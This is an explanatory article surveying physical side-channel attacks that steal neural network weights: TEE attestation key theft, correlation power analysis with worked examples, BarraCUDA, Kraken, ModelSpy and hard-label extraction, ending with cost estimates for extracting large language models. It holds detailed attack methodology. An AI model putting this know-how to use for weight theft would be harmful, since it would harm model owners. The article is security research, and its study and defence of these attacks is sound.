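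The researchers showed that stolen attestation keys also defeat Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, without breaking the encryption inside the GPU. They could run AI workloads without any enclave protection while the system appeared to be protected. The weights usually reach the GPU through an enclave on the main processor, so if the attestation report about that enclave is false, the attacker gets the weights before the GPU does. The researchers did not report stealing a particular model, but a real service that relied on the false report could lose all its weights at once.

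TEE.fail also worked on AMD servers with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature that prevents the host's software from reading encrypted memory. The feature does not protect against an attacker who reads the data from the bus.

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notes that enclaves are attractive because users can upload data to servers they do not control. Whoever controls such a server may also be able to open it and attach an interposer. Intel and AMD nevertheless treat such physical attacks as outside what their enclaves protect against, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company has no plans to provide a fix.

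## How do power and electromagnetic measurements reveal individual weights?

An attacker can work out weights one by one by measuring the chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions while it computes with them. Encrypting memory and buses doesn't protect the weights once they reach the arithmetic circuits. In the usual method, correlation power analysis (CPA), the attacker predicts the signal that each possible value of a weight would cause for many different inputs, then keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements.

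Correlation power analysis (CPA) works well on simple chips that do one multiplication at a time. On small GPUs, researchers have used it to recover weights from the first one or two layers of image-recognition networks. On a large language model, they have so far shown only that some information about the weights leaks.

### From a weight to a predicted signal

If z<sub>i</sub> is a neuron's partial sum so far, w<sub>i</sub> the next weight and x<sub>i</sub> the input it multiplies, then the next partial sum is:

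z<sub>i+1</sub> = w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> + z<sub>i</sub>

The first partial sum, z<sub>0</sub>, is zero. The attacker knows the inputs, so the first weight is the only unknown in z<sub>1</sub>. Finding that weight lets them calculate z<sub>1</sub>, which leaves the second weight as the only unknown in z<sub>2</sub>, and so on. However, an error in one weight carries over into later sums.

Testing each weight separately makes the search manageable. A filter with nine 8-bit weights then requires 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. If only the final sum leaked, the attacker would have to guess all nine weights together, from about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> combinations.

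To predict the signal, the attacker needs a leakage model, an assumed rule linking the value being processed to the signal. Qaiss and colleagues describe the two that researchers commonly use:

Hamming weight: signal = HW(z<sub>i</sub>)
Hamming distance: signal = HW(z<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ z<sub>i</sub>)

HW, the Hamming weight, counts the 1 bits in a number, and ⊕ marks the bits that differ between two numbers. Suppose a register holds 5, which is 0101 in binary, and the chip replaces it with 8, which is 1000. The Hamming weight of the new value is 1, but the Hamming distance between the old and new values is 3 because three bits changed.

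The better model depends on the hardware. Changing a bit takes energy, so the Hamming distance suits a register that keeps its old value until a new one replaces it. On microcontrollers, however, the wires that carry data are reset to zero before every instruction, according to Batina and colleagues. The number of bits that change is then the number of 1s in the new value, which is its Hamming weight. The Hamming weight also works for the first partial sum stored in a register that starts at zero, but later sums require the Hamming distance.

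### A worked example

Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker sends the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 7. The products are 5, 10, 15 and 35, or 101, 1010, 1111 and 100011 in binary. Their Hamming weights, or numbers of ones, are 2, 2, 4 and 3. If there is no noise and the signal follows the Hamming weight, the four measurements will show the same pattern.

The measurements come in units such as volts, and the attacker doesn't know how many volts each bit is worth. So they compare the patterns, using the correlation coefficient:

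r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Here p stands for the predictions, m for the measurements, and p̄ and m̄ for their averages. The result is 1 if the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A guess of 3 predicts 2, 2, 2 and 3, which gives r = 0.25 / √(0.75 × 2.75), or about 0.17.

| Guess | Products for inputs 1, 2, 3 and 7 | Number of 1 bits | Correlation |
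|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 21 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12, 28 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 35 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10, 20, 30, 70 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |

The correct guess matches exactly, but so do 10, 20, 40 and 80. Each number is double the one before, and doubling a binary number adds a 0 at the end, so the number of 1s stays the same.

Later partial sums can show which guess is right. If the second weight is 3, the attacker still can't tell 5 and 3 from 10 and 6, because every partial sum doubles. But if the neuron also has a weight of 70, the wrong starting guess of 10 would require that weight to be 140, and a signed 8-bit weight can't be more than 127. Given enough different inputs, no permitted value will fit the measurements as well, and the attacker can reject 10. A guess of half the true weights fails at the first odd weight, because half of an odd number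 isn't a whole number.

Large weights are common in 8-bit networks. According to *Kraken*, developers often scale each block of weights by its largest value when converting a network to integers, so at least one weight ends up near the limit of the 8-bit range. *Kraken* also suggests attacking the first two weights of a filter together, because the correlation for the first weight alone may be unreliable.

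Real recordings also include signals from everything else the chip is doing, so the correlation for the correct guess may be 0.1 instead of 1. With 100 traces, unrelated series often have correlations of about 0.1 by chance, so the correct guess would not stand out. With 10,000 traces, chance correlations shrink to about 0.01. Some wrong guesses are harder to reject because their predictions resemble the correct ones, as the predictions for 4 do in the table.

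An attacker who doesn't know exactly when the chip handles a given weight can calculate the correlation at every moment in the trace and look for a peak.

### The first attacks, on microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in CSI NN (2019). They measured the electromagnetic emissions of two microcontrollers of the type used in wearable devices, an 8-bit chip and a more modern 32-bit one. They sent random inputs to the network and applied CPA to the result of each multiplication, with the Hamming weight as the leakage model.

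The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a fraction that holds the digits. The 8-bit chip handles them one byte at a time, so the researchers could recover each byte separately. They reduced the number of guesses by assuming that weights lay between −5 and 5 and by accepting limited precision. Recovering the weights took about 1,000 traces on the 8-bit chip and about twice as many on the 32-bit chip.

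In one case the attack found a weight of 0.890625 instead of 0.89. A nearly correct encryption key would be useless, but Batina and colleagues point out that an error this small hardly affects a neural network.

The attackers did not need to know the architecture beforehand. Multiplications and activation functions look different in a trace, so they could count the neurons by eye. They could identify the activation functions by duration, since ReLU took about 6 microseconds on the 8-bit chip and the sigmoid about 189. To find the boundaries between layers, they tried to recover a neuron's weights under each of the two assumptions about where its inputs came from. The correct assumption gave a higher correlation.

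On the 32-bit chip, the attack reconstructed a network that recognises handwritten digits and has four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. The copy was 98.15% accurate, compared with 98.16% for the original, and the average error in its weights was 0.0025. For a small convolutional network with 8-bit weights, the copy was 78.11% accurate, compared with 78.47% for the original.

The choice of target also affected the correlation and the number of traces needed to attack the convolutional network. When the researchers measured the storage of the full product of each multiplication, the correct guess had a correlation of about 0.1, and they needed around 50,000 traces. Targeting the same result after the chip had shortened it to 8 bits raised the correlation to about 0.34, and 10,000 traces were enough.

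Qaiss and colleagues include CSI NN among the attacks that recovered only a few weights from the early layers of small models. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, which Batina and colleagues present as results for whole networks, although the results they show in detail are for single weights.

### Recovering every bit of a weight

*CSI NN* describes an attack that recovers a close approximation of a network's floating-point weights. *Guess My Weight* describes one that recovers all 32 bits of each weight. Exact recovery is difficult because there are about two billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −2 and 2, and neighbouring ones cause almost identical signals.

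The attack uses templates, which are statistical descriptions of the signal that the attacker builds on a practice device. The attacker measures the signal for each number of 1 bits at five moments in the trace, whereas ordinary CPA assumes that the signal rises or falls in proportion to that number. The researchers recorded 50,000 practice traces from 500 small networks with random weights. They then calculated how likely the target's recordings would be for each possible weight.

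They narrowed down the candidates in three stages:

1. They tested 40,001 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, counting only the sign, the exponent and the first 8 bits of the fraction, and kept the six best.
2. They searched more finely around each of the six, using 14 bits of the fraction, and chose the best result.
3. They tested the exact floating-point numbers close to this result, along with their negatives and the versions multiplied or divided by powers of two. These came to 22,550 candidates, which they compared using all 32 bits.

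The third stage included those versions because of the same near-ties as in the worked example. The true weight was 1.43, and the six best values from the first stage included 0.7150, 0.3575 and −1.43. Halving a floating-point number reduces its exponent by one and leaves its fraction unchanged. For an input of 0.5, the products with 1.43 and 0.715 have exponent fields of 126 and 125, which both contain six 1s. For an input of 0.3, the fields are 125 and 124, which contain six and five 1s, respectively. Only some inputs therefore distinguish the two weights.

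In trials using random selections from 5,000 traces, the attack found the exact weight 64% of the time with 38 traces, 99% with 171 and 100% with 263 or more. When it used the traces in the order they were recorded, it kept choosing the wrong weight, 1.43/256, until it had 446 traces. So 263 traces may not always be enough, although several hundred is still a small number.

The conditions were very favourable for the attack. The researchers targeted only the first weight in the first layer, which is multiplied at the very start of the calculation. They made the practice and attack recordings on the same physical board, reprogramming it in between. A real attacker would have to practise on a different board, which might behave slightly differently. The researchers leave this problem, and attacks on deeper layers, to future work.

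### Why parallel chips are harder to attack

An accelerator or GPU performs many multiplications at once, and a power measurement reflects their combined activity. The attacker can predict the contribution of the weight they are guessing, but the other multiplications act as noise. Averaging repeated measurements with the same inputs doesn't remove this noise, because the other multiplications are the same each time.

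*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* examines how quickly the signal fades. The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, considered a row of identical units that process the same input at the same time, each with a different neuron's weight. They compared the variation in power from one unit with the variation from all the others:

signal-to-noise ratio = variance of the target unit / variance of the other units

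If 16 units vary equally and independently, the ratio is 1/15, and the correlation cannot exceed 1/√16 = 0.25, even with perfect equipment. An attacker would need roughly 16 times as many traces as with a single unit. In the researchers' simulations, the ratio was close to zero for more than 16 units.

CPA can often work with weak signals, so there is no sharp limit. But the study argues that an attacker facing a highly parallel chip needs to measure emissions close to particular circuits, because the chip's total power use combines the activity of all its circuits. It cites an earlier attack on a commercial accelerator that recovered weights in the first two layers, but only for filters with a single input and output channel. Even two channels made the attack more complicated because of the parallel calculations.

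### BarraCUDA: weights from a small GPU

In BarraCUDA (USENIX Security 2025), Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards. The attacker has physical possession of the target board, can place a probe near its electronics, knows the network's architecture and has an identical board to practise on.

Predicting the partial sums requires knowing the order in which the program adds the products, which the architecture doesn't determine. The researchers had to work out this order from Nvidia's compiled software. They then ran networks with known weights on the practice board to find when each weight affected the signal.

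The main target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Candidates for each weight | About 35,000 | 256 |
| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Time to recover one weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Most traces needed for one weight | 20 million | 3 million |
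| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The attacker has to align the traces because a GPU doesn't always carry out each step at exactly the same moment. The attacker collects the traces only once and can use the same set for many weights. At six minutes per weight, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, but the calculations can run on many computers at once.

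Although the Orin Nano's weights have far fewer possible values, the researchers recovered fewer of them. Its processor multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers in a single step and stores only the total, so an attacker would normally have to guess four weights at once, from 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) combinations. The attack on 8-bit weights therefore requires chosen inputs. If three of the four inputs are zero, the total depends on only one weight. On the Nano, each stored 16-bit sum depends on only one new weight, so random inputs are enough as long as the attacker knows them.

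The attacker can set the inputs to the first layer directly, but not those to the second. Horvath and colleagues suggest, but did not demonstrate, collecting more traces and keeping only those in which the unwanted inputs happen to be zero, as they often are after ReLU. If each were zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would be usable. An attacker who needed 300,000 usable traces, the average for the Orin Nano's first layer, would have to collect about 2.4 million.

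Biases raised a similar problem. They were 16-bit numbers on the Nano, and the researchers recovered one with about 5 million traces. On the Orin Nano they were 32-bit numbers, which had too many possible values for the available computers to test.

Running many inputs through the network together did little to hinder the attack. With 16 inputs at a time instead of one, the Orin Nano used 14 times as many threads (separate strands of a calculation), but the attack needed only about 500,000 traces instead of 300,000. A small GPU can run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the extra work adds to the running time.

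Horvath and colleagues used a realistic design, EfficientNet-B0, but gave it random weights instead of trained ones. They also did not recover all of its millions of parameters. They say that doing so would take more computing power than they had, but that a well-funded company or government could have enough.

### Kraken: using the parallel calculations

*Kraken* (2026), which shares several authors with BarraCUDA, targets tensor cores, the parts of a modern GPU that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Large networks rely heavily on these cores, whereas BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's slower general-purpose circuits. Tensor cores do more calculations in parallel, which should make each weight harder to isolate, but many of those calculations use the same weight.

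An Nvidia GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps. In the network that the researchers attacked, each warp multiplied the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs at the same time. BarraCUDA's leakage model predicted the signal from one thread and treated the rest as noise. *Kraken*'s model predicts the total:

predicted signal = Σ HD(old partial sum, new partial sum)

HD is the Hamming distance, and the sum covers all 16 calculations. Summing helps the attacker tell candidate weights apart. With the inputs from the worked example, if four threads multiply a weight of 5 by 1, 2, 3 and 7 at the same moment, their products contain 2 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 11 ones. For a weight of 3, the total would be 9. An attacker who models only the first thread predicts 2 for both weights and has to treat the other three threads as noise.

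The second improvement is to use several moments in the same trace when the chip applies the same weight, as it does at each position of a convolutional filter. The attack adds the predictions for two or three of these moments and compares the total with a combination of the corresponding measurements.

The researchers tested both methods on a Jetson Orin Nano running a network with two convolutional layers. They recovered all 288 of the 8-bit weights in the first layer, which had 32 filters of size 3 × 3. In one example that combined three moments, the correct value ranked first among the candidates after just over 10,000 traces.

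The basic method's improvement over BarraCUDA is harder to judge. *Kraken* gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with "millions" for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights was also 300,000, and its maximum was 3 million. *Kraken*'s target was harder to attack, though, because it used tensor cores and ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. The gain from combining several moments looks more convincing.

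The attack still required chosen inputs. Each result depended on four weights, so the researchers set three inputs to zero and recovered one weight at a time. They expect attacking all four together would take more traces. They did not attack the second layer.

### A language model through glass

*Kraken* also describes an attempt to detect weights from a distance. The antenna was 100 cm from an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, with a pane of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights. An attacker at this distance would not have to open the computer or risk making the GPU overheat and shut down by removing its cooling.

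The test covered three weights, one from each of three tables in the model's first layer. The researchers recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 different inputs, or two million in total. Averaging 500 traces reduces random noise by a factor of about 22.

The attack then ranked 5,106 candidate values for each weight by how well the predictions matched the signal, with rank 0 as the best match. The true values of the three weights ranked 0, 4 and 11, so the attack identified only the first correctly. Random guessing would give an average rank of about 2,550, so the signal clearly contained information about the weights.

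But the researchers had made the problem much easier by assuming that they already knew seven of the eight weights behind each stored result, which a real attacker would not. *Kraken* describes a way around this, in which the attacker keeps the other seven inputs fixed and treats their combined contribution as a single unknown number. That leaves up to 2<sup>44</sup>, or about 18 trillion, combinations to test for each weight.

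Even this may be impossible on a language model, because each token's numbers are fixed, so the attacker can't vary one while holding the other seven constant. The researchers conclude that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the tensor cores, and that the long-distance attack is not yet practical.

They suggest that the attack might be more useful against a public model that a company has adapted with LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), a common technique that trains a relatively small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A thief could download the original model and extract only the new weights. That would reduce the number of weights to recover, but each one would be just as hard to recover. The three weights in the test belonged to the original model.

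### Architecture from across the room

Recovering a network's architecture from a distance is much easier than recovering its weights. Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented an attack called ModelSpy in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* at the NDSS security conference in 2026. It recovers the architecture, but not the weights, from up to six metres away with an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack.

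A GPU constantly gives off radio signals, for example from the clock that times its memory. The strength of these signals changes as the GPU reads and writes data, and different types of layer use memory in different patterns. Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise these patterns, using 2,560 architectures with known layers. They tested it on 260 new architectures, with five models of desktop GPU.

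The attack assigned 97.6% of the moments in the recordings to the correct type of layer and correctly estimated 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as the width of a filter. But mistakes in individual layers add up, so the reconstructed sequence of layers needed corrections equal to 14% of its length on average, and 20% for ResNet-101, a network with about a hundred layers.

Distance reduced accuracy more than walls did. In a separate test with one GPU, the share of moments assigned correctly was above 86% at five metres but fell to 42.3% at seven. A concrete wall reduced the accuracy in identifying the layers' settings from 88.4% to 85.7%.

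The difference in timescale helps explain why ModelSpy can do this when *Kraken* struggled to detect three weights. A layer runs long enough for ModelSpy to work with one reading every tenth of a millisecond, during which a GPU goes through more than 100,000 clock cycles. Detecting a weight requires picking out the tiny effect of a few bits changing in a single cycle. ModelSpy's recordings lasted only 0.12 seconds on average, while *Kraken* used two million traces.

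ModelSpy could not recover weights even from longer recordings, because the memory activity of an ordinary dense network doesn't depend on the weights' values.

The architecture is still useful to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues trained substitute networks with the architectures they had recovered. Adversarial examples made with these substitutes fooled the original networks almost as often as examples made with the exact architecture. BarraCUDA and *Kraken* both assume that the attacker knows the architecture, and an attack like ModelSpy could supply it. The attacker would do best to practise on the victim's model of GPU, because the share of moments assigned correctly fell to about 70% when the two GPUs came from different generations.

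## How much of a whole model has been recovered?

Attackers who measure power or electromagnetic emissions have copied whole networks only when the networks were small and ran on simple chips. On GPUs, they have recovered only the first layer or two. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from a device such as a camera or drone. To find out how much of the difficulty comes from poor measurements, they simulated an attacker with perfect measurements. Even this attacker could not recover an eight-layer network exactly, but it needed surprisingly few traces to make a copy that worked as well as the original.

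### An attacker with perfect measurements

The main target was a trained network that sorts the small pictures in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. It has six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. The simulated attacker knows the architecture and, for each picture, learns the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum, with no noise or alignment problems.

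The attacker then uses correlation power analysis to recover the weights one at a time, and calculates the next layer's inputs from them. Qaiss and colleagues also tried this on two larger image-recognition networks and, for comparison, on the encryption standard AES.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 | Exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 150,000 | Some weights still wrong |
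| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 | Failed in the second-to-last layer |

(This VGG-11 is a much smaller version than the one in the DeepSteal tests.)

AES is easy to attack in this way because, by design, a small change to the key scrambles the result, so a wrong guess predicts a completely different signal. But changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.5005 barely changes the product, and the chip's rounding may remove the difference.

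### Why neighbouring weights look the same

A 16-bit floating-point number has about three significant decimal digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. The gap is about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.008 between 8 and 16.

Suppose a neuron's partial sum is 10 and the next input is 1. A weight of 0.5 brings the sum to 10.5. The next possible weight, about 0.5005, would bring it to about 10.5005, but the chip can't store that number and rounds it to 10.5. Both weights leave the same bits in the register, so an attacker couldn't use this trace to tell them apart, even with perfect measurements.

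Other inputs might distinguish the two weights, because the two sums sometimes fall on either side of a rounding boundary and the chip then stores different numbers. In this example, the gap between the weights is a sixteenth of the gap between neighboring sums the chip can store, so this would happen for about one in 16 inputs close to 1, and more traces therefore help, but slowly.

The problem gets worse as the neuron adds more products, because the partial sum tends to grow, and adding a product several thousand times smaller than the sum doesn't change it. Qaiss and colleagues found that a weight and its nearest neighbour gave the same partial sum for about 25% of inputs if the weight was the first in its filter, and about 50% if it was the second. For weights late in a long sum, the figure was close to 100%.

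Different sums can have the same Hamming weight, which is the number of 1 bits they contain. Such ties were less common with the Hamming distance, so an attacker who could measure only the Hamming weight needed 20,000 traces instead of 5,000 to match the small network's accuracy.

Networks with 8-bit integer weights may be easier to attack, since adding integers doesn't normally involve rounding. Qaiss and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

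### Less variety in deeper layers

Correlation power analysis compares candidate values for a weight over many different inputs. An attacker can vary the picture, but the earlier layers transform it before it reaches a deep layer. A network that recognises cats has to discard most of the differences between one cat and another, and ReLU turns many of the remaining values into zeros. In a deep layer, the chip may therefore multiply a weight by the same few numbers in almost every trace.

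Earlier attacks often used random inputs, but in the simulation these produced the most errors in nearly every layer. Pictures like those the network was trained to recognise worked much better, probably because they caused more varied activity in the deeper layers.

A convolutional layer uses the same weight at many positions, so an attacker can also choose which position to target. The inputs may nearly always be zero at one position but vary a lot at another. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed when it used one fixed position for every weight. When it used the position with the most distinct inputs instead, it produced a copy that matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%.

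In a fully connected layer, each weight has only one input, so the attacker cannot choose a better position. If that input is zero in every trace, the attacker cannot recover the weight. But the weight also has no effect on the network's output for those pictures, so a copy usually works without it.

### Reversed signs

Floating-point formats store a number's sign in a separate bit. If all the inputs to a neuron are positive, as they often are after ReLU, reversing the sign of its first weight changes only the sign bit of the first product. This shifts the predicted Hamming weight by one, in the same direction, in every trace. Adding a constant to the predictions doesn't change the correlation coefficient, so it can't show which sign is right.

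The Hamming distance doesn't help either. If the attacker flips the sign of all the neuron's weights, the old and new partial sums both change sign, and the number of bits that differ between them stays the same. In principle, inputs of zero distinguish the two sets of weights, because they give the same product either way, but the difference is so small that any noise would hide it.

A reversed sign can do far more damage than a small error. Each neuron in the small network's last layer calculates the score for one category, so reversing the signs of its weights made the copy consistently wrong about that category. This sharply reduced accuracy in the tests with 6,000 and 7,000 traces. The attacker can fix the problem by testing the copy on a few labelled pictures from each category and reversing the signs where it does badly. For deeper networks, Qaiss and colleagues checked the next layer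 instead, because a reversed neuron gives that layer wrong inputs, which lowers the correlations for the weights that use them.

### Why an inexact copy can work

Small errors matter much less, partly because of rounding. In one test, Qaiss and colleagues changed a weight to its nearest neighbour and followed the partial sums through the rest of the filter. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the sums were identical to the originals. ReLU also removes errors, because it turns every negative sum into zero.

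The copy made from 5,000 traces was also about as useful as the original's weights for making adversarial examples. Most attackers would have no reason to collect many more traces to make an exact copy.

Deeper layers take more traces to recover. On VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to recover the second layer approximately, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, and ten times as many traces were not enough. Horvath and colleagues had expected deeper layers to need no more traces, because their attack assumes nothing about a layer's inputs.

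Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth, though three networks are not much evidence for an exact growth rate. Going from 8 to 11 layers took four times as many traces, and at that rate 21 layers would take about 2 million. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth over $5,000. If the cost rose in proportion to the traces, 2 million traces would cost about $50,000, which many companies could afford. A network of this size might therefore be recoverable with perfect measurements, which real attackers are far from having.

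### What happens with realistic noise?

Qaiss and colleagues next added random noise to the simulated measurements. When the noise typically shifted each reading by 4 bits, copying the small network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At 8 bits it took about 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough.

To estimate the noise in a real attack, they simulated BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues' attack on small GPUs, and adjusted the simulated noise until the success rate roughly matched the real attack's. This gave a typical error of 850 bits per reading. The Hamming distance between two random 16-bit numbers typically varies by only about 2 bits, so the noise was more than 400 times as large as the signal.

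They then repeated the simulation under conditions closer to those a real attacker would face. Both simulations used 12.24 million traces of an EfficientNet, the type of network BarraCUDA attacked.

| | BarraCUDA's conditions | A thief's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Network's weights | Random | Trained |
| Inputs | Random | Pictures like the training data |
| Weights recovered earlier | Replaced with the true ones | Used as they were, errors included |
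| Exact weights, first layer | 85.76% | 33.9% |
| Exact weights, second layer | 76.39% | 1.74% |

Three conditions changed at once, so random weights do not explain the whole difference. Having the true earlier weights probably mattered most in the second layer, because an attacker who has recovered only a third of the first layer's weights exactly will often miscalculate the second layer's inputs.

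Random weights may have made the first layer easier to recover. BarraCUDA drew them uniformly between −5 and 5, so most were of roughly similar size. A trained filter usually has many weights close to zero, and their products are more likely to be lost to rounding.

In deeper layers, random weights made recovery harder. With weights between −5 and 5, the numbers in the small network became too large for the 16-bit format by the fourth layer. With the smaller random weights that developers use at the start of training, the numbers shrank towards zero. In both cases, recovery failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, even without noise. Testing on random weights therefore overstates how well an attack works if it stops after a layer or two, as the GPU attacks have done.

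The noise estimate is indirect, and the percentages count a weight as wrong even if only its last bit is wrong. But an attacker who recovers only 1.74% of the second layer's weights exactly is still far from recovering a network with dozens of layers.

### Combining a side channel with queries

An attacker doesn't have to measure the weights directly. Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2024), in *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, used electromagnetic measurements only to tell whether a neuron was active, meaning that its sum was positive. They worked out the weights from the inputs at which each neuron switched. (Their 2026 version is called *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*.)

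The attack targeted microcontroller software whose ReLU takes the same time for positive and negative sums, to protect against timing attacks. The software builds a mask of 32 ones if the sum is positive and 32 zeros if it is negative, and uses the mask to keep or erase the sum. Timing doesn't reveal the sign, but the two masks differ in Hamming weight by 32, the maximum for 32-bit numbers. This difference is much easier to detect than the few bits that distinguish two candidate weights.

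The attack deals with one layer at a time:

1. The attacker records traces for random inputs and uses a standard algorithm to sort them into two groups by similarity. They don't yet know which group means "active".
2. They take an input from each group and use binary search to find a point between them where the neuron switches. As in the zero-pruning attack, each switching point gives an equation, and enough equations give the ratios between the weights.
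3. They match up the groups for all the neurons in the layer, which leaves only two possibilities for the whole layer. If they choose the wrong one, the equations for the next layer will not fit together.

The matching saves a huge amount of work. A layer of 256 neurons would otherwise have 2<sup>256</sup> possible combinations of signs.

Some neurons hardly ever switch between on and off. If a neuron is almost always off, the attacker can replace it with zero. A neuron that is almost always on behaves like a plain weighted sum, so the attacker can include its weights in the equations for the next layer. Neurons of these and similar kinds take more queries than ordinary ones. In the fourth layer of one test network, each took about 417,000 queries on average, compared with 51,000 for an ordinary neuron.

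The main measure of success was fidelity, here the share of test inputs for which the copy and the original give the same top answer. Two networks that are each right 60% of the time could agree on every picture or on as few as 20% of them. Coqueret and colleagues tested their copies on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures:

| | Fully connected network | Shortened MobileNetv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,721,802 | 5,234 |
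| Queries | About 67 million | About 456,000 |
| Accuracy of the original | 54.3% | 59.7% |
| Accuracy of the copy | 54.0% | 59.2% |
| Fidelity | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| Adversarial examples that also fooled the original | 96.7% | 95.8% |

MobileNet includes convolutional and pooling layers, which earlier attacks based on switching points could not handle. Most of the disagreement between the copy and the original came from the last layer. That layer has no ReLU, so the attackers had to train it on the answers they had collected. Replacing the copy's last layer with the original's raised its fidelity from 88.4% to 99.56%.

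To check whether the measurements helped, they also trained a copy on the same queries and answers without using any traces. For MobileNet, this copy's fidelity was only 21.1%.

### How realistic is the combined attack?

These results assume that one trace always shows correctly whether a neuron is active. When Coqueret and colleagues tested this on 12 neurons, a single trace was right 85.9% of the time. They calculate that a majority vote over 13 traces would raise this to more than 99.9%. For the larger network, that means about 870 million traces, which would take 100 days at 100 traces a second. Tens of thousands of the answers would still be wrong, so a real attacker might need more traces. The MobileNet attack would take less than a day at the same speed.

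The attack also has different requirements from correlation power analysis. The attacker must be able to send any input and adjust it very finely, whereas the simulated attacker only had to know the inputs. All the activation functions must be ReLU. But the attacker doesn't need a practice device or a prediction of how the signal depends on each sum. Coqueret and colleagues tested only a microcontroller. On a GPU, many neurons apply ReLU at the same time, which would make it harder to tell which were active.

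The networks were also quite weak. An attacker would have little reason to steal a network that gets 54% of CIFAR-10 right when free ones exceed 90%. The recovery of 1.7 million parameters is still the best evidence that an attacker could copy a fairly large network from signals as simple as "on" and "off".

Methods that use only queries are improving too, and could make the side channel unnecessary for some targets. The method in *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) consistently extracted at least eight layers of ReLU networks, while earlier methods barely managed three on networks of similar width. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses networks that return only a label. But the leading method for label-only networks looks efficient in theory and takes a huge amount of time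 in practice, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

### Could an attacker extract a large language model?

At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes for each 16-bit weight, a large language model would take hundreds of thousands of years on one machine. A rough cost follows from the price that Qaiss and colleagues give for renting a server with eight GPUs, which works out at $2.16 per GPU per hour:

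| Number of weights | Time on one machine | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11 years | $216,000 |
| 11 million (ResNet-18) | 125 years | $2.4 million |
| 1 billion | 11,400 years | $216 million |
| 70 billion | 800,000 years | $15 billion |

Using more machines saves time but not money. An attacker can work on different neurons in a layer at the same time, because their weights don't depend on each other. But the attacker has to find the weights within each neuron in order, and has to recover most of one layer before starting the next. ResNet-18 has 21 layers, and its longest filters have 4,608 weights, so at most about 97,000 weights have to be recovered one after another. That would take just over a year instead of 125 years. The attacker could shorten this further by dividing the candidates or traces for each weight among several machines.

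Better measurements would save much more. The simulated attack on ResNet-18 took about 0.8 seconds per weight, because it used far fewer traces than BarraCUDA. At that speed, recovering 70 billion weights would cost about $33 million. But even without noise, that attack failed before the end of a 21-layer network. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with several tables of weights.

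Collecting the data would also be difficult. A BarraCUDA trace of one layer contained 400,000 readings, so 20 million traces would contain 8 trillion. Horvath and colleagues suggest that a large GPU might need a separate probe for each of its main processing blocks, and the biggest GPUs have more than a hundred of these blocks.

None of this protects the text that people send to a language model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes attacks that extract users' prompts and models' answers, which contain much less information than the weights.

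### Would part of the information be enough?

Rakin suggests in Computer Architecture Today that attackers could use coarse information about a model's weights to help train a copy, instead of recovering the model completely. This information could include the weights' signs, the share that are zero, or the number of bits used to store them. He expects it to leak more easily as chips add optimisations that treat some weights differently from others.

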